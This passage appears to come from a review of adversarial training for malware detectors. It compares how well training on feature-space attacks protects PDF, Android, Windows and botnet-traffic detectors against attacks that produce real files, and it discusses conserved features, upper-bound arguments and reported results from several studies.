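Training on vectors helped the two structural detectors a lot, but about a third of the seeds could still evade them, a shortfall too large to be chance in a sample of 100. For PDFRate-R, training on vectors did at least as well as training on the real attack, though the gap between 96% and 100% is only four files.

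Tong and colleagues were surprised that PDFRate-B resisted EvadeML without any hardening. This is probably because inserting content changes how many times features occur much more than whether they occur at all. In one evasive PDF that Xu and colleagues examined, extra pages raised the number of objects from 11 to 230 and the number of pages from 1 to 68. Neither change would alter PDFRate-B's features, since both counts were already non-zero.

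Hardening on vectors also made the detectors less accurate on ordinary files. The usual summary of accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one. It stayed above 99% for the structural detectors and fell slightly below 99% for PDFRate-R. But the losses were concentrated at low false-positive rates, where a mail scanner has to run. At a rate of 1%, a scanner that checks 100,000 benign PDFs a day would raise 1,000 false alarms. Hidost caught noticeably less malware at false-positive rates below 1%, and so did PDFRate-R at rates below 1.5%. The detectors hardened on EvadeML kept roughly their original accuracy. For SL2013, lowering $λ$ from 0.05 to 0.005 gave the attacker more freedom, which made the detector slightly more robust but substantially less accurate.

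Tong and colleagues attribute the weak results on structural detectors to an attack model that has no connection to how PDFs work. Based on the labels condition, one way this could do damage is that the search can switch off /OpenAction/JS, a path to the exploit's script, and the result is then labeled malicious in retraining.

### Finding the features malware needs

To find conserved features, Tong and colleagues delete one object at a time from a malicious PDF, rebuild the file and run it in the sandbox. If the file still behaves maliciously, the path to that object isn't conserved. If the malicious behaviour disappears, they try replacing the object with one from a benign PDF instead, and the path counts as conserved only if this also stops the behaviour. Deleting an object can remove the paths that run through it, so the procedure also records these dependencies.

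This gives a separate list for each file, and the lists differ. To merge them, the procedure pools every feature conserved in at least one file. It then drops a feature, along with those that depend on it, if at least three times as many files can do without it as need it. SL2013 has 8 conserved features out of 6,087, Hidost has 7 and PDFRate-B has 4. The eight in SL2013 are /Pages, three paths beginning with /OpenAction, and four beginning with /Names. Only four of the eight involve JavaScript.

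The merged list is a compromise, so it can be wrong about a particular file. It includes /Names, but Xu and colleagues found that deleting /Names alone got one or two of their 500 files past the detector with the malware intact. A real attacker can therefore change such a file in a way that the constrained search forbids, so containment fails.

PDFRate-B's list has a similar weakness. Tong and colleagues built it by deleting each conserved path and noting which features went to zero. This shows that removing the object removes the feature, but an attacker may be able to remove the feature and keep the object. One of the four features is the count of JavaScript keywords. Xu and colleagues found a lower count in 10,728 of the 16,985 evasive PDFs they produced against PDFRate, because the targeted reader runs scripts even when the keyword is missing. A lower count isn't always zero, so some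 of those changes would not have affected PDFRate-B.

### Why conserved features are not enough on their own

If attackers can't change these features, a detector could use only them. Tong and colleagues tried this with SL2013's eight conserved features, and EvadeML failed on all 100 seeds. But the detector was poor at telling malware from benign files. When they set it to flag 4% of benign PDFs, it missed 11% of the malware. A detector that checked only whether a PDF contained JavaScript missed 14% at the same false-positive rate. Many benign files also have pages, scripts and actions that run on opening, so features that malware needs don't necessarily distinguish it from benign files.

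Standard statistical methods for choosing features can miss conserved ones because they favor features that predict malware in the training data, even if attackers can easily change them. A missing author name, for example, is a strong sign of malware because attackers often don't bother to fill one in, but adding a name is easy. Tong and colleagues trained a linear classifier with a penalty that forces it to rely on few features, and tightened the penalty until eight remained. Only three of those were conserved, and the detector was easy to evade. The classifier used all eight conserved features only when they loosened the penalty enough to keep 510 features.

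The approach that worked keeps every feature in the detector and restricts only the simulated attacker. With $S$ as the set of conserved features, the search becomes

$$\min_x\; f(x)+\lambda\sum_i (x_i-x_{M,i})^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_i=x_{M,i}\ \text{for all } i\in S$$

The retraining loop stays the same. Robustness to EvadeML rose from 62% to 87% for SL2013 and from 70% to 100% for Hidost, and PDFRate-B stayed at 100%. Accuracy on ordinary files recovered, with an AUC of about 99.8% for Hidost and above 99.9% for the other two. At very low false-positive rates, this version of Hidost was still somewhat worse than the one hardened on EvadeML.

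The detectors became more robust even though the constraint makes the set of simulated attacks smaller. This makes sense if the attacks that the constraint removed had the wrong labels, because the search can no longer produce a "malicious" vector without the exploit. The remaining 6,079 features of SL2013 can still change in any combination, including many that no PDF could have.

The choice of features to fix matters in ways that are harder to explain. When only the features that involve JavaScript were fixed, as a human expert might choose, SL2013 reached 100%, better than with all eight fixed, but Hidost reached only 53%, worse than with nothing fixed. Tong and colleagues describe the evidence on small variations in the set of fixed features as mixed.

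### Attacks the detectors had not trained on

The results so far favour training on the real attack, since the defender trained on EvadeML and then faced EvadeML. An actual defender doesn't know which attack is coming. Tong and colleagues therefore ran five other attacks against the hardened detectors:

- Mimicry merges the features of benign PDFs into a malicious one and writes the result into a real file. It works only against PDFRate.
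- Mimicry+ improves on Mimicry by copying the 30 PDFs that the detector considers most benign, and by using only files that the sandbox confirms are still malicious.
- Reverse Mimicry goes the other way and injects a malicious script into a benign PDF. Tong and colleagues used 376 existing files that still showed malicious behaviour in the sandbox.
- MalGAN trains a neural network to add features to a malware vector until the detector passes it.
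- A custom attack rewrites seven keywords, including /JavaScript, as hexadecimal codes. The PDF standard allows this, but PDFRate's feature extractor doesn't recognise the codes.

Tong and colleagues gave exact figures for several of these tests in a conference talk. The table shows robustness to each attack. Conserved features are defined only for binary features, so PDFRate-R has no figure in the last column.

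| Attack | Detector | Hardened on EvadeML | Hardened on vectors | Hardened on vectors, conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicry+ | PDFRate-R | 6% | 100% | – |
| Mimicry+ | PDFRate-B | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse Mimicry | PDFRate-R | 32% | 100% | – |
| Reverse Mimicry | PDFRate-B | 97% | 98% | 100% |
| Reverse Mimicry | a structural detector | 28% | 47% | 97% |
| Custom attack | PDFRate-R | 30% | 100% | – |

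After training on EvadeML, PDFRate-R resisted it on 96% of seeds but resisted Mimicry+ on only 6%. It had apparently learned to recognise the kinds of file that EvadeML produces from 40 seeds. The vector search can change any feature in either direction, so it exposed the detector to a much wider range of changes. PDFRate-B's figures in the "hardened on EvadeML" column are for the original detector, because EvadeML never found anything to retrain it on.

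MalGAN produced the largest contrast. Tong and colleagues report 0% robustness in most cases for the detectors hardened on EvadeML, and 100% for all three detectors hardened with conserved features fixed. They count the attack as realizable because it only adds features, which an attacker could do against a structural detector by adding the matching objects to a PDF. But they tested only feature vectors, and built no PDFs to run in the sandbox. The feature-space detectors had trained against this kind of attack, so the Mimicry+ and Reverse Mimicry results are better evidence that the training carries over to real files.

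The custom attack breaks the method's assumption by hiding keywords, which removes features that were supposed to be impossible to remove. A version of PDFRate-B that used only conserved features caught none of the altered files. The version hardened with those features fixed still caught 98%, and the one hardened on feature vectors with nothing fixed caught all of them. The attack produced vectors outside the set that the constrained search allowed, so the inequality gave no guarantee. The hardened versions presumably still worked because retraining had spread their reliance over many other features.

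### How strong the evidence is

These transfer tests are the best evidence so far that an abstract attack model can protect against real attacks. The detectors hardened with conserved features fixed were trained without any real evasive files, but they resisted several attacks that work in different ways. Hardening with the most powerful real attack available would have protected less well against most of the others.

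But the tests were not equally demanding. EvadeML and Mimicry+ use the detector's own scores to choose what to try next. Reverse Mimicry and the custom attack use no information about the detector, so they show how well it detects a fixed batch of files. An attacker who studied the hardened detector might find a better attack. EvadeML also stops searching after 20 generations, and Xu and colleagues caution that a detector that survives their search isn't necessarily robust. Tong and colleagues found that running EvadeML for more generations made little difference, but they checked this only for the version of SL2013 trained against EvadeML.

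Xu and colleagues began with 10,980 malicious PDFs from a public archive called Contagio and kept 500. They excluded most of the files because they showed no network activity in Adobe Acrobat Reader 8.1.1 running on Windows XP. All 500 exploit one of two buffer overflows in Acrobat Reader, catalogued in 2007 and 2009. Malware that exploits a different flaw might need different features, so the list of eight could be quite different for current attacks.

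Tong and colleagues also tested only one defence, the retraining loop, because no other defence fitted all their detectors. They expect meaningful conserved features may be harder to find when features are continuous. The hidden activations of a language model are continuous, as are most features in image recognition.

### Later tests of the idea

Consistent with the weaker PDF results, *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) reports that retraining an Android malware detector on feature-space attacks gave too little protection against attacks on real apps.

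Other researchers also use domain knowledge, but build it into the features or the model. Attackers can alter almost any feature of a Windows program's file by padding the program with useless sections or calls, so *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* hand-picks 40 features that are difficult to change without the source code. *More Is Never Less* instead builds domain knowledge into the model. It evaluates its detector, which is designed to resist additive attacks, on 224,965 Android apps spanning four years, a dataset that addresses the problem of old data better than Contagio can.

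*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) lets a simulated attacker insert or delete anything within a limited number of branches under the root of the PDF's object tree. Even one branch allows many changes, since /Pages alone covers 1,195 features and so 2^1195 possible vectors. Because each change stays within a few branches, the detector can be trained against all the changes at once without flagging too many benign files. It wrongly flagged 0.56% of them, whereas an earlier attempt to retrain a PDF detector on evasive files had pushed the rate as high as 85%. Attackers who ignored the limit could still evade the detector, but one version of EvadeML that Chen and colleagues had adapted to the defence needed 3.7 times as many edits.

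In the most direct re-test, *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the conserved-feature detector as a baseline for its own. The rebuilt detector wrongly flagged 4.96% of benign files on Contagio and 12.59% on a newer collection of about 24,000 benign and 21,000 malicious PDFs, while catching about 97% of the malware on both. A rebuilt version of the detector by Chen and colleagues wrongly flagged about a quarter of the newer benign files. Both detectors were trained on Contagio, so part of the rise probably comes from changes in ordinary PDFs since that dataset was collected. But hardened detectors also tend to err towards calling files malicious, and more varied benign files would expose that.

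Liu and colleagues also attacked the rebuilt detector. It classified 94% of files correctly under a gradient-guided attack and 71% under a genetic one. Both attacks flip features directly, so some of their successes may correspond to no working PDF. Under Reverse Mimicry, which produces real files, the detector classified just over 50% correctly, compared with the 97% that Tong and colleagues reported for a structural detector. The two studies used different attack files, and a rebuilt detector may not match the original, so it's unclear which difference caused the gap.

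## How feature-space tests can miss the real attack

Training on altered feature vectors protected PDF detectors against several attacks on real files. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether the same approach works for botnet traffic, text and Windows malware. In each case they trained one copy of a model on examples from an unrealistic attack that needs little compute, and another on the same number of examples from a realistic attack. They then ran the realistic attack against both copies and the original model. Their term "realistic" is broader than "realizable" because it also covers attacks on feature values that respect the known constraints between those values.

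The table gives robust accuracy under the realistic attack.

| Task and dataset | Realistic attack | No hardening | Hardened on unrealistic examples | Hardened on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic, Neris | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Rbot | FENCE | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Virut | FENCE | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
| Text, Rotten Tomatoes | TextFooler | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
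| Text, Tweet Offensive | TextFooler | 11.56% | 19.20% | 43.21% |
| Text, AG News | TextFooler | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |
| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

The protection from unrealistic examples ranged from complete, for botnet traffic, to almost none, for Windows malware.

### Measuring direction and distance

To explain the differences, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared where each attack moved its examples. Let $x$ be the original vector, $x_u$ the result of the unrealistic attack and $x_r$ the result of the realistic one. The two measures are

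$$\text{cosine similarity}=\frac{(x_u-x)\cdot(x_r-x)}{\|x_u-x\|\,\|x_r-x\|}\qquad\qquad \text{aggressiveness}(\hat x)=\frac{D(x,\hat x)}{D(x,x^{nn})}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if both attacks move the example in the same direction, 0 if they move it in perpendicular directions and −1 if they move it in opposite directions. Aggressiveness is the distance an attack moves the example, divided by the distance from the original example to $x^{nn}$, the nearest example of the attacker's target class that the model already classifies correctly. $D$ is straight-line distance. For malware, $x^{nn}$ is the nearest benign file that the detector passes, so an aggressiveness of 1 means the attack moved the malware as far as it originally was from that file, though not necessarily towards it. Dividing by this distance makes it possible to compare datasets whose features have different scales.

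In the five-feature example, the malware's vector is (1,1,0,0,0) and the benign file's is (0,0,0,0,0), so they are √2 apart. An attack that removes $a$ moves a distance of 1, so its aggressiveness is 0.71. The real attacker adds $c$, $d$ and $e$ and moves a distance of √3, so its aggressiveness is 1.22. The two attacks change different features, so the cosine similarity of their moves is 0.

Neither measure directly shows whether the test set contains the real attacks. Even if a very large test set contained all of them, the search might return a vector in some other direction because the model is weaker there. But if the real attack moves examples a greater distance than the test allows, some real attacks must lie outside the test set.

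### Botnet traffic

A botnet is a group of infected computers that an attacker controls remotely. The detectors were neural networks that classified summaries of network traffic, and the data came from three botnets, Neris, Rbot and Virut. Features in this data depend on one another. For example, the total number of bytes must equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection.

The realistic attack, FENCE, follows the gradient but keeps these relations intact. It sorts related features into families, changes the feature with the largest gradient, and adjusts the rest of its family to match. The unrealistic attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which ignores the relations. When Dyrmishi and colleagues checked the results against a list of constraints, all the FENCE examples satisfied them and none of the PGD examples did.

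Training on the unrealizable vectors that PGD generated still protected the detectors completely, and it reduced their performance less than training on FENCE did. On Virut, the area under the curve was 79.96% before hardening, 78.75% after training on PGD and 71.91% after training on FENCE.

The two attacks moved traffic in similar directions, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.88 on Neris, 0.97 on Rbot and 0.90 on Virut. PGD changed every feature it was free to change, mostly by small amounts, while FENCE left most features alone. Both still exploited the same weakness, making their largest change to a count of bytes sent through port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic.

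The setup also nearly met the containment condition. Dyrmishi and colleagues limited both attacks to a distance of 12, so FENCE's vectors lay within the distance PGD could search. PGD moved less on average, with an aggressiveness of 0.12 on Neris compared with 0.49 for FENCE, probably because the researchers stopped it as soon as it found a vector that evaded detection.

These results are weaker evidence about real botnets than the 100% figures suggest. FENCE is itself a feature-space attack. Its designers say that its vectors can always be turned back into traffic, but Dyrmishi and colleagues did not convert them, and knew of no attack on botnet detectors that edits traffic directly. The experiment therefore shows that training against an unconstrained feature-space attack can protect against a constrained one. The Rbot detector was also poor to begin with, with an area under the curve of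 63.52%, when guessing would give 50%. The paper also reports the best robust accuracy as 99.70% in its discussion but 100% in its table.

### Text

The text models sorted film reviews, tweets and news stories into categories. The unrealistic attack, DeepWordBug, changes letters in the words that most affect the model's prediction, turning "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy". The realistic attack, TextFooler, replaces words with others of similar meaning and might produce "faintly executed comedy".

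Hardening on DeepWordBug's letter changes raised robust accuracy against TextFooler by 1 to 8 percentage points, while hardening on TextFooler itself raised it by 10 to 32. Dyrmishi and colleagues then extended the DeepWordBug training from 5 passes through the data to 20. Robust accuracy fluctuated but never reached the level that 5 passes of TextFooler training had produced.

Direction and distance don't explain this shortfall. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured both from the activations of the model's last hidden layer. On Rotten Tomatoes, the mean cosine similarity between the two attacks was 0.89, about the same as for PGD and FENCE on Neris, and their aggressiveness differed by only 0.06, much less than on Neris. Yet unrealistic examples gave full protection on Neris but little on Rotten Tomatoes.

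The researchers attribute this to DeepWordBug's examples bunching together. They measured spread as the total distance of an attack's examples from their common centre. For positive film reviews, TextFooler's examples were 71.7% more spread out than DeepWordBug's, so training on DeepWordBug left parts of the boundary unprotected. The two main measures don't show this difference because they are averages, and a tight cluster and a wide one can have the same mean direction and distance.

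The text case is also weak evidence about impossible inputs, since anyone can type "pKorly". Dyrmishi and colleagues call DeepWordBug unrealistic because its results look wrong to a reader. A proofreading tool filtered out 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful examples and only 7.31% of TextFooler's. Both attacks edit real text, so the experiment compares two realizable attacks, one of which is easier to spot.

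In the PDF experiments, a detector hardened on EvadeML was still easy to evade with another real attack. But text models hardened on TextFooler resisted PWWS, another realistic attack, about as well as they resisted TextFooler. On Rotten Tomatoes, hardening raised robust accuracy against PWWS from 12.22% to 27.51%. However, both attacks replace words with synonyms, so PWWS was not a very different test from TextFooler.

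### Windows malware

The malware experiment used the most realistic attack of the three. AIMED applies up to ten changes to a Windows program file, runs the result in a sandbox to check that it still works, and uses a genetic algorithm to search for variants that evade the detector. The detector was a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees. It used 24,222 features, such as the system functions a program imports and how often each byte value occurs.

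A random forest has no useful gradient because its output changes in jumps. To use PGD, Dyrmishi and colleagues trained a separate neural network of about the same accuracy and attacked that instead. They also used MoEvA2, a genetic attack on feature values that needs no gradient, both with and without constraints on the features. They ran each attack on the same 1,500 malicious files, added the altered versions to the training data, and retrained the forest.

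Only training on AIMED's real files clearly helped. Training on PGD examples raised robust accuracy by 0.58 percentage points, or about six files in a test set of roughly 1,070. Training on MoEvA2 examples lowered it slightly, from 76.25% to 75.75% with constraints and 75.35% without. Increasing the number of unrealistic examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no noticeable difference. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if unrealistic examples don't help on a small scale, more computation won't make them useful.

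Training the forest on AIMED raised its robust accuracy to 95.24%, but that accuracy was measured only against AIMED, so the forest may be much less robust to other real attacks.

### Impossible examples that were also too small

The researchers' explanation is that the real attack reached regions that the feature-space attacks never explored. The mean cosine similarity between AIMED's moves and those of each other attack was 0.39, much lower than for text or botnet traffic. The attacks differed far more in how far they moved files. PGD and both versions of MoEvA2 had a mean aggressiveness of about 0.02, meaning they moved files about 2% of the distance to the nearest benign file, while AIMED's mean was 42.26.

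This suggests another reading of the result. Unlike AIMED's examples, the unrealistic ones matched no real file and stayed within a tiny neighbourhood of each original. An over-approximation contains every vector the real attacker can reach, plus some that it can't. The vectors in this experiment left out AIMED's larger changes, so the experiment did not test whether an over-approximation protects against real attacks.

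Results from the constrained version of MoEvA2 support this reading. All its examples satisfied the constraints, while nearly all those from the unconstrained version broke them. But both versions moved files by about the same small distance, and neither helped. This evidence is only suggestive, because satisfying the constraints doesn't prove that a matching file exists.

Raising the budget alone would not have fixed the test. Dyrmishi and colleagues tried several limits for PGD and found that its largest move stopped growing at a limit of 0.1. This is probably because PGD had already fooled the neural network by then. To cover AIMED's moves, the search would have had to continue past its first success and change the same features as AIMED. AIMED altered 266 features in every one of its examples, many of them imported functions, while MoEvA2 altered only the byte frequencies at the end of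 the vector.

The paper's table gives a standard deviation of 629.34 for MoEvA2's aggressiveness and 0 for AIMED's. These entries are almost certainly swapped. Aggressiveness can't be negative, and MoEvA2's averages 0.02 over 1,500 files, so its standard deviation can't be much above 1. If 629.34 belongs to AIMED, much of its average of 42.26 probably came from a few files that moved very far, and a typical file may have moved much less. But Dyrmishi and colleagues separately report that AIMED's largest move was much longer than PGD's, so at least some of AIMED's vectors lay well outside the set that PGD searched.

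The cosine figures are also odd. All three unrealistic attacks have the same mean (0.39) and standard deviation (0.17) when compared with AIMED, although PGD changed almost every feature and MoEvA2 only a few. This could happen if the researchers compared the final vectors instead of the changes, because three vectors that are still close to the same starting point all make nearly the same angle with AIMED's. The distance gap is therefore better evidence that the attacks did not overlap.

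### Other differences between the three experiments

The random forest is another possible reason for the failure. A decision tree compares each feature with a threshold, so a tiny change has no effect unless it crosses that threshold. PGD's examples fooled the neural network, but many may not have changed the forest's classification. Retraining a forest on vectors it already classifies as malicious changes it little. This can't be the whole explanation, because MoEvA2 doesn't need the neural network and did no better.

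The researchers also hardened the models in different ways. For botnet traffic, they used full adversarial training, so as the detector improved, the attack had to change the examples more to succeed, up to the budget. For malware, they generated the examples once, before retraining, so the examples stayed as close to the originals as they were at the start. This difference, as well as the data, may partly explain why hardening gave complete protection in one case and none in the other.

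In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) tested such choices on Android malware by varying the data, features, classifier type and training settings. They found that realizable examples made detectors more robust only under some conditions, that the type of classifier strongly affected how well adversarial training worked, and that adding more adversarial examples can help substantially. These results limit how far the finding about 6,000 examples extends, since that finding comes from one forest, one training method and very small changes. Bostani and colleagues also criticise earlier malware studies for relying on simple retraining instead of the full minimum-over-maximum procedure.

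### Android detectors under both kinds of attack

An Android malware competition held at a 2025 conference on secure machine learning allows a more direct check of the upper-bound argument, because it scored the same detectors in separate tracks for feature-space and real-app attacks. Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues organised it to compare detectors in a realistic setting. A detector qualified only if it wrongly flagged no more than 1% of benign apps. Its score was its robust accuracy on malware, meaning the share of 1,250 malicious apps that it still caught under attack.

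Both attacks used genetic algorithms to try to lower the detector's score. In the feature-space track, the algorithm added or removed entries in the app's feature vector, starting from features common in benign apps. Some kinds of feature could only be added. According to the repository of ELSA, the European project behind the benchmark, such constraints ensure that a real app would still work after the same changes. In the other track, a tool edited the app itself, for example by inserting a permission or disguising the name of a component, and discarded any edits that stopped the app from building. The genetic algorithm then combined the remaining edits, rebuilt the app and ran the detector on it.

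The table gives the scores that *DeepTrust* reports. The paper's detector, also called DeepTrust, won the feature-space track. Its score against the real-app attack comes from the paper's own test, not an official entry.

| Detector | No attack | Feature-space attack, up to 25 changes | Feature-space attack, up to 100 changes | Real-app attack, up to 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 77.28% | 0.48% | 0.00% | 3.76% |
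| SVM-CB | 75.36% | 4.16% | 2.32% | 4.88% |
| Sec-SVM | 75.36% | 14.96% | 5.44% | 11.68% |
| C-PCT | 59.60% | 4.56% | 0.24% | 35.84% |
| DeepTrust | 78.32% | 43.28% | 19.92% | 77.68% |

SVM-CB is a version of Drebin that limits the weight of features whose usefulness changes over time. C-PCT is a neural network that its developers update as new apps appear.

A feature-space test gives an upper bound on vulnerability only if the detector catches no more malware under it than under the real attack. With 100 changes, this held for all five detectors, but the gap in detection rate between the two attacks ranged from under 3 percentage points for SVM-CB to 58 for DeepTrust. Someone using the feature-space score as a forecast would expect DeepTrust to miss four in five malicious apps, but the real-app attack got fewer than one in four past it.

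The detectors' ranking also changed, with C-PCT fourth of the five under the feature-space attack and second under the real one. Even valid upper bounds on each detector's vulnerability don't determine which detector is safer, because the bound can be much looser for one than for another.

With a budget of 25 changes, the bound held for the other four but failed for Sec-SVM, which caught 14.96% of the malware under the feature-space attack and only 11.68% under the real-app attack. The feature-space test would therefore have made Sec-SVM look more robust than it was against the real-app attack. At 50 changes, Sec-SVM's feature-space detection rate dropped to 10.64%, just below the real-app figure. Someone who had tested only the smaller budget could not have seen the problem without running the real-app attack.

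It is hard to say how much of the gap comes from impossible vectors, because the two tracks gave attackers different information and may have set different limits. The feature-space attacker knew which features the detector used and the real-app attacker did not, so some of the gap may come from the real-app attacker being weaker. *DeepTrust* describes a limit of 100 altered features in both tracks, but according to ELSA's repository, the real-app track limits the size of the injected data. An app could stay under a size limit while changing more than 100 features, or reach it after changing far fewer.

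The real-app figures may also overstate some attacks' success. The tool checked that modified apps would build, but Scano and colleagues found that apps that build can still crash. If some evasive apps in the competition were broken, the detectors would score higher against working malware than the table shows, and the gap to their feature-space scores would be wider.

### How DeepTrust resisted the attacks

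DeepTrust's high scores could partly reflect a search that failed to find its weaknesses. The detector passes each app through a strongly hardened neural network and, if that network doesn't classify the app as malicious with high confidence, through a second, more lightly hardened one. If neither produces a verdict, it uses the first network's score. The attacker sees one score and doesn't know which network produced it. *DeepTrust* argues that this hinders the attack, because changes that fool one network may not fool the other.

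An attacker who knew the design could try to lower both networks' scores at once. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's attack on PAD-SMA, which also combines two networks, rarely succeeded until it targeted both networks this way. The genetic algorithm in the competition didn't use knowledge of the design, so 19.92% may be well above DeepTrust's robust accuracy under the worst attack with 100 changes. Its 77.68% against modified apps may also be well above its worst-case accuracy, for the same reason.

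The result is still informative about training on vectors, because DeepTrust never modified an app during training. It flipped entries in feature vectors, up to 100 at a time for the first network and 75 for the second, and left alone the features that an app can't lose without breaking. The resulting detector caught 971 of the 1,250 malicious apps under the real-app attack, only eight fewer than with no attack. The same attack cut the number of apps Drebin caught from 966 to 47, so it was not weak in general.

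A separate test of the components suggests that training on altered vectors helped more than running the networks in sequence. Under a feature-space attack with 25 changes, an ordinary network caught 15.28% of the malware and an adversarially trained one caught 31.36%. Running the two in sequence caught 40.08%, but it wrongly flagged 1.66% of benign apps, compared with 0.38% for the ordinary network alone. The test didn't include real apps, so it can't show how much each component helped against them.

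This outcome is the opposite of the Windows result, where training on altered vectors did nothing against real files. DeepTrust's training changed about as many features as the attackers could, made only changes that would leave an app working, and ran the attack repeatedly as the networks learned. The Windows experiment did the last two only in part or not at all, and its changes were far smaller than the real ones. The studies also used different platforms, features and models, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

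## The case for training only on attacks that can be carried out

Training on altered vectors helped DeepTrust but not the Windows malware detector. Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) argue in *How to Train your Antivirus* that a defender should train a malware detector on every change that an attacker can make to a real program, and on no others. The training set $B(x)$ would then equal the reachable set $R(x)$.

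They give three reasons:

- Training on changes that no attacker can make explores parts of the feature space that have no bearing on evasion. This wastes training, and perhaps also some of the model's capacity, meaning its limited ability to fit a complicated boundary.
- Robustness within an arbitrary budget says little about malware, because a malicious program doesn't have to resemble the original and can do any amount of extra work.
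- A model that learns to resist one kind of change becomes biased towards that kind, and may become more vulnerable to others.

The argument for training on all feasible changes follows from the inequality, because leaving one out breaks the containment condition. Including infeasible changes doesn't break containment, so the argument for excluding them depends on whether training on them makes the model worse.

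### An attacker that edits sandbox reports

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tested their approach on a detector used in a commercial antivirus product. The detector reads a report of what a program did in a sandbox, including the files it opened, the Windows settings it changed, the commands it ran and the system functions it loaded. A report has about 1,000 entries on average, in 13 categories. The data came from 8,600 benign programs and 17,600 malicious ones from three malware families.

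The attacker uses reinforcement learning. It earns a reward when the detector's malware score falls, and it learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. At each step it decides whether to add or replace an entry, which category to change, and what kind of text to insert, such as a random string or a word common in benign reports. It can also replace the entries that an explanation tool identifies as most important to the detector's decision.

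The rules are meant to keep the malware working. The attacker may not remove entries, but it may add them to any category and replace them in any category except system functions, where a replacement could break the program. If it renames a file, it changes the name throughout the report, so that any command that runs the file still points to it.

This attacker edits sandbox reports directly and never builds a program. Running each modified program in the sandbox takes 150 seconds, and Tsingenopoulos and colleagues estimate that a full training session done that way would take about seven years on their equipment. Editing reports took 45 hours. They argue that a defender, unlike an attacker, doesn't need a working program, only the features it would produce. Their method is therefore itself a feature-space attack, with constraints that stand in for real programs, much like the search that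 holds conserved features fixed.

To check that the edits were possible, they changed the sandbox's monitoring software to alter the malware's system calls as the malware ran, and inspected a handful of the runs. They also describe how malware could carry code that does the same thing, but didn't build a set of evasive programs.

The researchers hardened the detector over 15 rounds. In each round they trained a new attacker, added its altered reports to the training data, labeled as malware, and retrained the detector. They then trained one more attacker from scratch and tested it on reports that neither it nor the detector had seen.

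The table gives that final attacker's success rate. One detector separates malware from benign programs, and the other also identifies the malware family. The gradient-based comparison uses standard adversarial training, which doesn't check whether a program could produce the altered input.

| Detector | Hardening | Up to 1,000 changes | Up to 2,000 changes | Accuracy on unaltered reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
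| Malware or benign | None | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| Malware or benign | Gradient-based | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| Malware or benign | Feasible report edits | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |
| Malware family | None | 100% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Malware family | Gradient-based | 99.5% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Malware family | Feasible report edits | 0.0% | 0.5% | 98.8% |

The paper's text gives the final success rate as 0 in every case, but its table shows 1.6% and 0.5% at the larger budget. The improvement is still very large, and accuracy on unaltered reports did not fall.

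Hardening also changed what the detectors relied on. For the malware-or-benign detector, the explanation tool pointed less often to file entries and more often to system functions, the only category in which the attacker couldn't replace anything. Tong and colleagues had to find their conserved features before training, but this detector shifted towards similar features during training.

### How well the evidence supports excluding infeasible changes

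The results support the claim that gradient-based examples did little good, but they don't show that the examples did harm. Accuracy on unaltered reports stayed the same or rose slightly, and Tsingenopoulos and colleagues didn't measure model capacity. They also don't report how far the gradient-based training moved its examples. If it moved them only slightly, that may be why the training failed, as may have happened in the Windows comparison.

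The objection to arbitrary budgets also applies to their own test. They chose limits of 1,000 and 2,000 changes and called them generous because an average report has about 1,000 entries. But malware could add 10,000 entries, and doubling the limit raised the attack's success rate against the malware-or-benign detector from 0 to 1.6%.

They also state a theorem that if an attacker earns a reward of 1 for evading the detector and 0 otherwise, the detector resists attack with probability $p$ exactly when the best possible attacker's expected reward is $1-p$. This nearly restates the definition of robustness, but it turns robustness into something that reinforcement learning can estimate. The theorem doesn't show that a trained attacker is the best possible one, so the search condition still matters.

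Tsingenopoulos and colleagues cite research on image classifiers by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich to support the claim that the wrong training can increase vulnerability. When Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tried gradient-based training, attack success fell slightly or didn't change. The closest evidence for malware is the Windows comparison, where training on one unrealistic attack lowered robust accuracy by less than one percentage point. They didn't test the claim directly by training one detector on feasible changes and another on the same changes plus infeasible ones.

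### Two attacks with the same code fragments

McFadden and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, applied this kind of hardening to Android malware. Their attacker may insert code fragments from a fixed collection taken from benign apps. For detectors that use Drebin features, the collection has 3,143 useful fragments. The fragments only add code, so they can turn features on but not off.

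McFadden and colleagues compared their attack, REPLICANT, with the older code-transplanting attack by Pierazzi and colleagues. They gave both attacks the same code fragments, so any difference in results comes from how each attack chooses among them. The older attack always picks the fragment that seems to lower the detector's score most. REPLICANT uses reinforcement learning to learn which sequences of fragments work.

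To harden the detectors, they used white-box versions of both attacks, which have access to the detector's score and unlimited queries. Over 15 rounds, they added each attack's evasive variants to the detector's training data. REPLICANT trained a new attacker in each round and kept every evasive variant it found during training. New variants became scarce as the detectors improved, so the researchers doubled the attacker's training length every five rounds.

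The table gives average attack success rates across seven types of detector.

| Hardened on | Success of REPLICANT | Success of the older attack |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| Older attack | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Training on REPLICANT brought the average evasion rates of both attacks below 17%, although the older attack still evaded one of the seven detectors 51.2% of the time. Detectors hardened on the older attack were over five times as vulnerable to REPLICANT as those hardened on REPLICANT. Training on the older attack probably still gave some protection, since a white-box REPLICANT attacker evaded unhardened detectors 99.9% of the time in a separate test.

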